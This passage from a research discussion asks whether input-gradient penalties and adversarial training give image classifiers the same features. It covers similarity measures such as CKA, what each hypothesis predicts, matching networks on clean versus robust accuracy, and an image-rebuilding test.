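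A low distance on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a penalty and adversarial training produce the same features. Researchers should use several measures and also test behaviour, such as transfer and the response to silhouettes. They should also check that each measure can distinguish a standard network from an adversarially trained one. If it can't, its failure to distinguish the penalised network from the adversarially trained one isn't evidence that their features are the same.

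The number of images used to measure similarity also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at about ten images per ImageNet class, or 10,000 in total. A version that focuses on close neighbours needed more, so the researchers used 30,000 for it.

### What each view predicts

If adversarial training changes which features a network uses by testing those features under attack, then penalized networks should use different features from adversarially trained ones even when both are equally robust. The penalized networks might transfer less well or depend more on faint textures. The difference should be larger than the variation between random seeds, and it should appear with smooth activations, where the penalty trains properly. It would be especially convincing if the networks also had the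 same clean accuracy.

If adversarial training is a data-dependent penalty, the clearest prediction is that the searched-direction penalty should match it in both robustness and features at equal clean accuracy. The input-gradient penalty should also match it at small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear, but fall behind as the budget grows. Penalties on the weights alone should do worse at every budget.

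If robustness itself determines the features, equally robust networks should have the same features, whatever method made them robust. Plotting the features against robust accuracy should then give a single curve for all the networks, including those trained on noise or built with a Lipschitz constraint. The previous view allows equally robust networks to have different features if they became robust in different ways, so this test is the main way to distinguish the two views. It works only at levels of robustness that all the methods can reach.

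The results could also be mixed. Input gradients might depend only on robustness while transfer depends on the training method. In that case, the three views would be right about different kinds of representation.

### Does matching on robustness remove the effect?

A serious objection to matching on robust accuracy is that it may remove the difference the comparison is supposed to measure, because a network's features may be what makes it robust. Suppose that at equal clean accuracy, a penalized network is 52% accurate under attack and an adversarially trained one is 56% accurate, because the penalized network relies more on fragile features. Matching them requires strengthening the penalty or weakening adversarial training, and either change also makes their features more alike.

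Matching on clean accuracy avoids this, but it leaves a difference in robustness that could explain a difference in features. The two matches test different things, so a study should report both. A difference in features that remains at equal robust accuracy is strong evidence that the training method itself matters. If the difference disappears, the features may be either a cause or a result of the robustness.

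The image-rebuilding experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could help tell these apart. One could rebuild the training images separately from the features of a penalized network and an adversarially trained one, then train new networks on each set in the ordinary way. The two original networks should have equal clean accuracy, so that the match does not remove the effect. If the images from the adversarially trained network produced more robust new networks, its features would explain at least part of its advantage. If both sets produced equally robust networks, the advantage would more likely come from something rebuilt images do not pass on, such as how smoothly the network combines its features. Euclidean attacks would suit this test best, because rebuilt images passed on almost no robustness in the maximum norm.
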